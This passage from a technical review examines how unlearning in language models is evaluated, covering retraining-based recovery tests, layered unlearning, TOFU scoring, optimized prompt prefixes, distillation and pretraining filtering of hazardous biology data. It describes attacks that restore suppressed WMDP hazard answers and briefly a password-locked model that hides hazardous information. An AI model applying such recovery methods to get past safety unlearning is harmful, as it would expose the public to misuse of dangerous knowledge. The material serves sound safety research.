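Another explanation, from a reader of Roger's post, is that random birthdays have nothing in common, so the model must memorise each one separately, and training on some might not bring back the others even if they were still there. Roger replied that exact years are also fairly isolated facts, so if the reader were right, Years should have recovered less well than WMDP and MMLU. But all three recovered about equally. The RMU result is also hard to reconcile with the reader's explanation, since retraining on some random birthdays did bring back the others when RMU had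 suppressed them.

Later work on models that take images as well as text supports the same conclusion. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models had learned the invented items by fine-tuning, and their accuracy on those items collapsed much faster during unlearning. The proposed reason is that pretraining ties a fact to much other useful knowledge, while a fact added later stays relatively isolated. *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for such models, tests the two kinds of knowledge separately because one may be harder to unlearn than the other. A faster collapse doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed more thoroughly, though. The Harry Potter novels in MUSE were also added to the model late, and rounding the weights was enough to bring much of them back.

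### Finding facts that were hidden on purpose

A low score on V is informative only if the test can detect facts that are still there. Deeb and Roger checked this by building a model whose weights certainly still held the birthdays. They froze the second half of its layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half, so that the layers that had learned the facts could not change, and unlearned the birthdays using only the second half.

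They also made the hiding selective by using other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress the answers for some people and keep giving them for others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. After retraining on T, accuracy on V quickly rose to 83%.

So the test can recover individually hidden facts, even random ones. But the model recovered only to 83%, which is 85% of its 98% score before unlearning, even though none of the learned layers had changed. A recovery rate of 88% is therefore compatible with a model that has lost nothing. Deeb and Roger caution that it's unclear how well the result carries over to facts hidden in less artificial ways.

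They also tried RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. After they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, retraining on T gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model did.

### Hiding facts in separate places

In the artificial model, all the suppression happened in the same half of the network. Deeb and Roger thought their test might fail if each fact were suppressed in a different part of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not restore the others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a method on a similar idea in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*.

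They think the original result occurs because ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set disables the mechanism for all of it. To prevent this, they divide the set into parts and unlearn it in stages. With three parts, A, B and C, they first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. Retraining on C should disable the last mechanism but leave the earlier ones, which still suppress A.

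They tested this on Zephyr-7B. The table shows accuracy on one part after retraining on another, using either multiple-choice questions or plain text.

| Dataset | Retrained on, tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, three parts | C, A | 54% | 58% | 29% | 32% |
| Years, three parts | A, C | 55% | 58% | 50% | 53% |
| WMDP, four parts | B, A | 46% | 47% | 29% | 51% |
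| MMLU, three parts | B, A | 52% | 65% | 30% | 54% |

The columns for ordinary RMU reproduce the main finding in another model. Layering protected the part that the model unlearned first, but retraining on that part largely restored the part it unlearned last.

In the WMDP row, a tester who retrained the layered model on questions would have measured 29% and might have concluded that the facts in A were gone. Retraining on text raised the score to 51%, slightly more than for ordinary RMU. The pattern is the same on MMLU. If the text covered the same facts as the questions, it can't have supplied the answers to A, because retraining on the questions hardly raised that score. More likely, the facts were still in the weights and retraining on questions was the wrong attack. On Years, neither format worked, so we can't tell whether the layered model had lost those dates or they were just harder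 to recover.

Roger describes an even harder case, in which a developer trains a model to give hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password and makes it otherwise resistant to fine-tuning. The information would clearly be in the weights, but retraining on T would not recover it. He thinks strong resistance to fine-tuning is unlikely when the attacker has full access to the weights, and he thinks this is why the test is usable at all.

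### How well the independence holds

The argument holds only if T gives no help with V, and Deeb and Roger tested this directly only for the birthdays. For the other datasets, they relied on random splits, separate subjects and the removal of similar questions. They had no practical alternative, because there is no version of Llama 3 that has never read about the 20th century.

Some facts can also help a model answer questions about others in ways that are hard to see by reading them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports leakage even between questions about different invented people. In Years, the form of the questions might be enough to cause leakage. The options for Juan Carlos are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and the correct year is neither the earliest nor the latest. If that were common, a model could learn from the 628 retraining questions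 to avoid the earliest and latest years, and guessing would then give 50% accuracy instead of 25%.

The layered models provide some evidence that the retraining questions didn't supply most of the answers. On Years, retraining on the questions in C left accuracy on A at 29%. If the questions had taught the model a general trick for picking the right year, it should have done better on A as well, unless the suppression also blocked the trick. In the four-part experiment on WMDP, the equivalent accuracy was 25% to 33%, depending on which later part Qian and colleagues used for retraining. This evidence is limited because the layered models aren't a proper substitute for a never-trained one.

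A toy experiment in the same study shows how overlap can produce recovery. Qian and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise clusters of points on a plane, then unlearned groups A and B. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%, but accuracy on A recovered much less when the groups were in separate regions. Relearning B also changes the classifier's answers for nearby points in A, so some of the 93% probably came from what the classifier learned about those points from B.

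### Facts and skills

The test is much harder to apply to a skill. Learning to write one program helps with writing the next, so a tester can't split coding into T and V and expect the two to be independent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit of their method, and removed skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason.

In his post, Roger is more optimistic about removing skills than about testing for them. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which a developer could in principle remove from a model in the same way as other facts. A reader objected that networks seem to use different internal mechanisms for memorised facts and for skills, so results for one may not carry over to the other. This is a serious gap for hazardous knowledge, because someone who wants to misuse a model may need help with procedures more than with separate facts.

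### Newer methods under the same test

Developers of newer methods have adopted the test, and some report that retraining recovers much less. Xiao and colleagues used it in their cybersecurity experiments with minor component unlearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a test on five topics of real-world facts. After retraining on two of the topics, the unlearned model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three at 200 steps, 8 at 600 and 9 at 1,000. Recovery was low, but it had not clearly stopped by 1,000 steps.

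In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoided TOFU and MUSE because facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Like minor component unlearning, RepSelect makes most of its changes along directions in which activations vary less. They found that, for hazardous text, the directions with the most variation mainly carry content shared with ordinary text, such as common words and broad topics.

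RepSelect was tested on three models and five datasets, two of which covered harmful behaviour instead of knowledge. After retraining, its reduction in the probability of the removed answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five older methods. The comparison makes the older methods look especially weak, because every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted slightly. By that point, NPO and RMU had barely lowered the probability of the biology answers, even before retraining.

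After unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the held-out WMDP biology answers a probability of 0.017, which rose only to 0.033 over ten passes of retraining on other biology facts. Sondej and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and aimed the retraining at the same weaker directions. That attack raised the probability only to 0.023. These results are better evidence of removal than any method in the original study produced, but they come from RepSelect's own developers, and the layered models had also looked safe until someone retrained them on text.

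## Fictional authors: when the recovery test supplies the answers

Deeb and Roger's test works only if the facts used for retraining don't help a model guess the facts used for testing. On TOFU, the best known benchmark about invented people, a model that had never encountered any of the fictional authors got better at questions about some of them after training on others. Benchmarks of this kind seem to rule out such help, because nobody can work out one fictional author's birthplace from another's.

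### How TOFU scores forgetting

For *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the full set to get their original models. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each size, they also fine-tuned the two pretrained models on only the remaining authors, which gives models never trained on the forget set. Because the authors are invented, neither Llama-2-7B nor Phi-1.5 could have learned about them in pretraining.

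Invented facts can still resemble each other. In a trial batch of 50 authors, GPT-4 put most of the birth years in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and filled the book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues then specified each author's birthplace, birth date, genre and parents' professions in advance, and supplied words from real book titles. This made the biographies more varied, but GPT-4 still wrote all 200 from the same template.

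One way to score an answer is ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that MUSE also uses. Llama scored 0.36 before learning about any of the authors and 0.98 afterwards. It probably scored as high as 0.36 beforehand because the answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question.

The truth ratio avoids this problem by comparing a correct answer with wrong answers in the same form:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

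Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer to question $q$, the five $\hat{a}_i$ are wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for each answer's length in tokens. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the reworded answer is a sentence ending in "Historical Fiction", and one wrong answer ends in "Romance".

Suppose the original model gives the correct sentence a length-corrected probability of 0.60 and the wrong sentences an average of 0.12. The truth ratio is 0.20. If unlearning divides all these probabilities by ten, the model may stop giving the answer, but the ratio stays at 0.20 because the correct sentence's probability is still five times the average for the wrong ones. If unlearning instead lowers only the correct sentence's probability, to 0.15, the ratio rises to 0.80.

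To score a whole forget set, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question, once with the unlearned model and once with the never-trained one. They compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the value where the share of ratios below it differs most between the models. If that largest difference is $D$ and there are $n$ questions, rearranging their formula gives

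$$p = 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

They call this p-value the forget quality. A value above 0.05 means that the test can't reliably tell the two models apart.

The smallest forget set has 2 authors and 40 questions. If 12 of the never-trained model's ratios and 24 of the unlearned model's fall below 0.8, and the difference is no larger at any other value, then $D = 0.30$ and $p = 2e^{-3.6} = 0.055$, which narrowly passes. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same $D$ gives a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-16}$. An unlearned model can therefore pass on the small set because there are too few questions to detect a difference.

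An advantage of forget quality is that it doesn't automatically reward lower knowledge scores, since a model also fails if it favors correct answers less than the never-trained model does. But a model that produces gibberish can pass, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, much as the never-trained model does. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality alongside a score for general usefulness. None of their four unlearning methods did well on both. When Llama had two authors to forget, its forget quality never exceeded 0.01, which by the formula means the distributions differed by at least 36 percentage points. Some models passed on larger forget sets but were no longer usable.

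*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such measures detect knowledge. It compared 30 models trained on the forget-set facts, in varied wordings, with 30 trained on similar data without those facts. Given a random model from each group, a version of the truth ratio would rank the one trained on the facts higher 95% of the time, and ROUGE would do so 79% of the time.

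### Small changes to the questions

Researchers rely on a few benchmarks. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

Thaker and colleagues tested whether the results change when the questions are altered slightly. They put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about Nikolai Abilov, whom the model was supposed to forget, and one about Adwoa Ampomah, whom it was supposed to remember. A model never trained on Abilov gave Ampomah's name correctly and made up an answer about Abilov. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either question. Thaker and colleagues also tested the embedding-corrupted prompts of Liu and colleagues, a method that uses a classifier to detect questions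 about forgotten subjects and garbles them before they reach the model. The classifier did not flag this prompt, and the model named both authors.

The question about Ampomah contains nothing about Abilov, so the model must still have retained Abilov's name. Over the whole test, though, the refusal-trained model and the classifier more often treated the pair as forbidden, so their scores on remembered authors fell sharply. Gradient ascent had looked worse on separate questions, but its scores hardly changed when the questions were paired.

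On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took the general-knowledge questions that an unlearned model should still answer and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better with the new option, since it was easy to rule out, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by about 28 points, to near chance. We would expect this if a hazardous term distorts the model's processing of everything after it. The standard benchmark did not reveal this damage because it keeps hazardous and harmless material in separate questions.

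A simple filter can also get almost perfect results on TOFU without any unlearning. Nearly every question and answer pair contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues searched for the names in the forget set and replaced the model's output with a refusal when one appeared. In the largest forget set, the filter missed one of the 400 questions because it used only a surname. The filter blocked no questions outside that set.

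In the first version of Liu and colleagues' method, the classifier had relied on a similar shortcut on WMDP. The evaluation software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and the classifier identified harmless questions by the word "college" in that line. Without the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

### Training on some authors improved answers about others

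Three of TOFU's creators were among the researchers who later questioned recovery tests based on it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues describe a multiple-choice version of TOFU with ten questions about each author. They trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors was significantly higher after the training than before.

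Phi-1.5 had no memory of these authors to recover. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would probably have concluded that the model still held the facts.

Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the data but don't identify them. Part of the improvement could come from practice with the multiple-choice format. A tester could measure that effect by training the model on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject.

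A model could also learn a pattern in the options, such as the correct one often being longer or more specific than the others, and use it to answer questions about any author. A tester could check for this by removing the questions and seeing whether the trained model still picks the correct options more often than chance.

The fictional authors may also share facts. GPT-4 chose names to suit the birthplace and year of birth, so a model that has learned how names and birthplaces go together for 50 authors can make better guesses about the next one. Some repetition in the book titles also remained. One of the books in Hu and colleagues' relearning experiment on TOFU is called "The Whisper of Hearts". The overlap would be clearest if the split put questions about the same author on both sides. Feng and colleagues describe the people as distinct, but each author has ten questions, so this is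 true only if all ten stayed on the same side.

In a related experiment, they tested whether it matters if relearning uses the same kind of text as unlearning. One model had unlearned biology through NPO on multiple-choice questions, and another through RMU on research papers. They retrained each on retain-set questions and, separately, on retain-set papers. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. A tester who picks the other format may therefore conclude too early that the facts are gone, as happened with the layered models that recovered from plain text but not from questions.

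### How much information fits in a prompt prefix

Prompts can supply information too. Łucki and colleagues put one optimized string of 100 tokens in front of every WMDP biology question, which raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculated that this string is long enough to contain the answers to hundreds of questions.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes 15 bits, so 100 tokens can carry

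$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits.}$$

Identifying one of four options takes 2 bits. For 55% of about 1,300 questions, that makes

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits.}$$

Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers, so the test can't show whether the model remembered them.

The second figure doesn't account for guessing. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest also scores 55%, and storing 40% of the answers takes about 1,040 bits. This lower requirement strengthens the claim that the answers could fit in the prefix.

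However, the fact that the answers could fit in the prefix is little evidence that it contains them. A string of 100 random tokens has the same capacity and contains no biology. The search for the prefix used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Any information in the prefix about the other 1,267 questions would have to come from the models used in the search or from patterns that those six answers share with the rest. The model would also have to decode the prefix by matching each question to the right part of it, and the calculation gives no reason to think it could.

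Feng and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. They used that copy and seven of the questions to find a prefix, which they added to the start of each question for the ordinary model. This model had neither unlearned anything nor trained on the test. With the prefix, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

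They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. The search could have drawn all the answers from the memorised copy, but the prefix could also have helped the ordinary model use lettered options or recall biology it already knew. Searching for a second prefix with the ordinary model and the same seven questions would help separate these explanations. If the second prefix raised the score as much as the first, the memorised answers would have contributed little.

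Whichever explanation is right, the experiment weakens the earlier result by showing that a prefix can raise a model's score by 14 points when there is no unlearning to reverse. Łucki and colleagues' prefixes raised the RMU model's score by 24 points and the NPO model's by 16.5. The models and prefixes differ between the experiments, so we can't simply subtract 14 from those gains, but most of the NPO gain could be an improvement that any model would show.

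### Letters, answer texts and open answers

The 53.9% for the RMU model comes from letter scoring. When Feng and colleagues checked the model's written answers instead, accuracy with the prefix was 26.3%, little better than without it.

The meaning of 26.3% depends on whether the model saw answer options. If it was choosing among four answer texts, it was guessing. If it had to produce the answer without options, guessing would have scored almost nothing, so the model would have known about a quarter of the answers. Feng and colleagues call the test open-ended in one place and describe it as choosing the most probable text in another. On either reading, the prefix mainly helped the model pick letters.

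Relearning gave a similar result. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models nearly matched the original model's biology accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, where the NPO model did especially badly.

Letter scoring can still detect information that text scoring misses, because a model may recognise an answer that it would be unlikely to write. A model that picks the right letter for hundreds of questions must have information about the answers, and if the test didn't supply it, the weights did.

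The format can reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues measured how little extra text it took to make Zephyr-7B answer each of 100 questions correctly. Compared with the original model, RMU and NPO both made this slightly harder when the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and much harder when it had to be the most probable of all tokens. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made it harder but NPO made it easier.

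They also tested these models on chemistry, which none of them had unlearned. On the two tasks with letters, the RMU model did about as well as the original, but the NPO models did worse. So some of the apparent forgetting in the NPO models is probably general damage.

### Which recovery claims hold up

The results from optimized prefixes are now weak evidence on their own. For RMU, this changes little, because training on ten plain-text samples of general biology had already restored most of the lost score. Those samples contained no lettered options, so the model couldn't have learned a pattern in the options from them.

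The NPO and refusal-trained models did train on ten multiple-choice questions. They could have learned the format and perhaps some pattern in the options, although the smallest training set for Phi-1.5 had ten times as many. The recovery of LLMU's biology answers in Hindi is also still valid, because translation doesn't involve searching for a helpful string.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned WMDP by representation misdirection, the approach behind RMU. Training them on a few biology samples brought back answers about cybersecurity, and vice versa. Leaked facts can hardly explain this, because papers on viruses don't describe how to attack a computer network. Unrelated Wikipedia text had no such effect, so a small amount of training isn't enough by itself to restore the answers. Most likely, unlearning had suppressed both subjects in the same way, and training on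 either one weakened that suppression.

Retraining on hundreds of questions is harder to judge. Deeb and Roger used 628, more than Feng and colleagues needed to see an improvement in Phi-1.5. Deeb and Roger also had a never-trained control only for the random birthdays. Patterns in the questions may have contributed to their recovery rates for facts learned in pretraining, but we don't know how much.

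A control matters most when models are retrained on TOFU. Hu and colleagues included one in their experiment with missing book titles, and the control recovered none of the titles. The models also had to write the titles themselves, so they couldn't have benefited from patterns in a list of options. A control matters less when the weights are rounded, because rounding adds no facts, although it can still change how well a model answers in general.

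### Giving the never-trained model the same test

Choosing the retraining text carefully can limit information injection. *BLUR* (2025) runs its relearning tests on text that lacks the information needed to answer the questions, and varies how closely the text relates to them. For WMDP, the texts range from meaningless filler to general college biology. This keeps a model from learning the answers directly from the text, but it doesn't rule out what happened with Phi-1.5, whose training questions also lacked the answers about the other authors.

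Putting the never-trained model through the same recovery test is the more reliable control, and the recovery fraction requires it. If Phi-1.5 had been the never-trained model in a relearning experiment, its improvement would have shown how much a model could learn from the test itself, whether through the format, the options or shared facts. If the test uses a prefix, the tester should put the identical string in front of the questions for both models.

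Dorna and colleagues built this comparison into their test of unlearning measures. They retrained the unlearned and never-trained models on the forget set itself, which supplies every answer, and compared how much each improved:

$$r = \frac{\text{improvement of the never-trained model}}{\text{improvement of the unlearned model}}$$

They capped the result at 1. If the never-trained model improves from 0.30 to 0.45 and the unlearned model improves from 0.30 to 0.60, $r$ is 0.5, so half of the unlearned model's improvement matches what a model without the facts would learn from the test.

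The ratio was 0.48 with ROUGE and 0.43 with the truth ratio, so unlearned models tended to improve about twice as much as never-trained ones. But when Dorna and colleagues measured the probability of the reworded correct answer instead, the ratio was 0.98, so there was almost no difference. The choice of measure also affected which models they compared, because they included only models that appeared to have forgotten the facts by that measure.

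*UNO* (2025) applies the same control to models that generate images. The experimenters retrained unlearned and never-trained models on 20 examples of a forgotten category and counted how often it appeared in new images. Every unlearned model produced the forgotten category less often than the never-trained model did in the experiment with handwritten digits, and more often in the one with celebrity faces. The category came back in both experiments, but only the result with faces was evidence that the unlearned models had kept something.

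## Relearning compared with models that never learned the facts

Studies of unlearning often report how few training steps it took to restore removed answers. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because models also learn new facts quickly. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small language model invented facts. For the typical fact, about four weight updates were enough to give the right answer a 90% probability among eight candidates. If an unlearned model needs four updates to answer a question again, it may have retained the answer or learned it from scratch.

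Psychologists deal with this by comparing relearning with first learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus described the effect in 1885: people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. The difference is known as savings, and in its simplest form it is a share of the original effort:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{first}} - T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

If someone needed 20 repetitions to learn a list of words and 15 to relearn it a year later, the savings are 25% of the original repetitions, even if they couldn't recall any of the words before relearning. Nelson (1978), in *Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory*, found savings for items that people no longer recognised. A multiple-choice benchmark is a recognition test, so a model that fails it may still retain information that would speed up relearning.

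Nobody can count the steps a language model needed to learn one fact during pretraining. The tester therefore has to measure $T_{\text{first}}$ on a model that never learned the fact, using the same retraining as for the unlearned model.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using speech recognition models that learned one language and then switched abruptly to another. In a model that switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled input. Even so, models that had switched languages relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it. Most of what survived was in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Faster relearning therefore shows that something survived, but not necessarily the words or facts being tested.

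### Same outputs, different relearning speed

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' probabilities were almost the same.

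This is close to the best result unlearning could achieve if we judged it only by outputs. The two models should score nearly the same on a benchmark in either language.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result with a larger model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and then copied one that knew only addition and subtraction. The larger model relearned multiplication and division much faster than the model it had copied learned them.

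Copying another model might itself make a network quicker to train, so the experiment included a control: a network with random weights, trained to copy the same never-trained model. This copy learned the missing subject about as slowly as the never-trained model did. Since both copies had almost the same outputs, the difference in speed must have come from what the first copy had learned before copying.

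The experiment used small models and broad skills, so we can't infer from it whether individual facts survive in the same way. A model trained on Korean may have kept word fragments and grammar while losing most of the content of its Korean training text. But the experiment does show that a model can match one never trained on the skill on every measured output and still have much of the lost ability in its weights.

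### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

The control suggested that distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, could remove what unlearning leaves behind. If the copied model no longer expresses a subject in its outputs, a new network has little opportunity to learn that subject from it.

Lee and colleagues first unlearned Korean with each of three methods: gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. They measured the result by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. With the third method, this loss rose from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean and only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of

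$$\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$$

The unlearned model's predictions on Korean text contained almost no information about Korean. A fresh network trained to copy these predictions then learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model relearned it, and in some experiments nearly as slowly as a network that had never been trained.

The copy's results depend on how well the original unlearning worked. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where it had left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations the model was supposed to forget. The even-prediction method had left the model with 80% and 1.3% on the same two measures.

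The main drawback is cost, since the fresh network needed as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues started the copy from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ none of the old weights remain. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model never trained on the facts, and took 60–80% as much compute as training that model. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas leaving a subject out from the start requires checking all of it.

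On WMDP, the gain was smaller. Lee and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, but had enough compute to repair it with only 300 million. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the model relearned WMDP answers more slowly than ordinary unlearned models, but it scored about five points lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting they used for their comparisons on Korean and arithmetic, MMLU accuracy stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. They expect a developer with the original data and more compute to do better, but they haven't shown this.

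### Models that never read the hazardous text

These WMDP results still lacked a comparison with a model that had never been trained on the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to providing one by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on the same collection with most of its documents on dangerous biology removed. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not have less training data.

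The stronger of two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. The weaker one used a classifier to restore some of them in the final stage of training. Neither filter did much harm to general ability. The filtered models scored 43% and 45% on MMLU, and the unfiltered model scored 45%.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on biology papers related to WMDP. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. They report that this is more than ten times what existing methods applied after pretraining could withstand, and note that earlier studies had consistently undone such methods within several hundred steps.

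If filtered models, which lack the answers, learn them only slowly over thousands of steps on relevant papers, then a model that answers again after a few hundred steps on similar papers probably didn't learn the answers from those papers.

Training on Wikipedia text gives even clearer evidence, because the text contains hardly any of the answers. This training didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions, but it quickly restored the scores of models that had undergone circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original directions. Doshi and Stickland had no filtered models as a control when they found that training on general web text restored their unlearned models' biology answers. The Wikipedia comparison used different models from theirs, but it supports the view that such text restores access to facts without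 teaching them.

Another test distinguished missing facts from an inability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well, so they could understand the subject and use facts they were given. The models with circuit breaking did badly. A model that can't use an answer it has just read will also fail without the passage, whether or not it has the fact stored.

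A filtered model is still an imperfect stand-in for one that lacks only the targeted facts. The list of terms included ordinary laboratory vocabulary, so the filtered models may also have missed background knowledge that helps a model learn from biology papers. In that case they would learn more slowly than the ideal comparison model, and a recovery fraction based on them would overstate how much an unlearned model had kept.

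Later work on filtering has found larger gaps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining text token by token. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a 30th of the compute. The gap grew with model size, and they report that filtering was ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method. They also discuss gradient routing, which tries to confine a subject to one part of the network from the start of training and may tolerate more labelling errors than filtering does.

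### Hazard questions that models answer from the options alone

The filtered models scored about 40% across all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had not read most of the hazardous material.

Part of the reason is that the questions contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. They also showed three larger models only the answer options. The models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had been guessing independently, we would expect about 20 such questions ($1{,}273/4^3$).

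The table shows accuracy on those 405 questions and on the remaining 868. The last column uses text scoring and covers the 1,076 questions that make sense without their answer options.

| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

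With text scoring, the filtered models fell to about the level of guessing, so most of their advantage over guessing came from seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model and the model with the weaker filter extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by only about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with multiple choice can't explain why the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one.

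However, the 405 questions measure some knowledge as well as test-taking tricks. The stronger filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the other questions, so the removed documents must have helped a great deal. A model that knows some virology can often pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Dropping the 405 questions therefore removes some that test real knowledge along with those that contain obvious clues.

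These scores let us narrow the earlier recovery fractions for Zephyr-7B after training on ten retain-set samples, for which we had to guess how a never-trained model would score. If it would score 40%, the fractions for RMU and NPO are

$$\frac{61.6-40}{64.4-40} = 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{52.7-40}{64.4-40} = 0.52$$

The original Zephyr scores higher than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, so a version of Zephyr never trained on the hazardous material might score above 40%, which would lower both fractions. Either way, Zephyr's 29.9% after RMU was probably well below what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score.

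O'Brien and colleagues also raised the filtered models' scores without teaching them correct facts. They optimised an adjustment to the models' internal activations on 32 other questions, and it worked surprisingly well with multiple choice but not with text scoring. They suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing an option. In the last stage of pretraining, they also trained models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to lower the scores, but it often raised them, perhaps because any text about biology makes such tricks easier to use.

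### Three histories for the same fact

The training data of filtered and unfiltered models differs by millions of documents, so comparing them can't show whether relearning is faster because a model has seen a particular fact before or because it is generally familiar with the subject. Zhou separated the two explanations by giving one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, three different histories with each of 576 invented facts.

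One fact is that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the "learned" history, the model trained on that statement. In the "exposed" history, it trained on Myrorak's registry code and on a statement that zoridium is the element of something else, so both names appeared in its training data but were never connected. In the "wrong" history, it trained on the statement that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Zhou rotated the facts between histories so that differences in difficulty would cancel out.

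All versions then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the first ones. Finally, Zhou taught each version the correct fact and measured how quickly it improved. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, out of eight possible elements, its log-odds are

$$L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gain after $u$ updates is the change from the model's own starting point:

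$$g(u) = L(u) - L(0)$$

Zhou averaged this gain over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and called the result $\bar{g}$. The savings are then a difference between two gains:

$$S = \bar{g}_{\text{learned}} - \bar{g}_{\text{exposed}}$$

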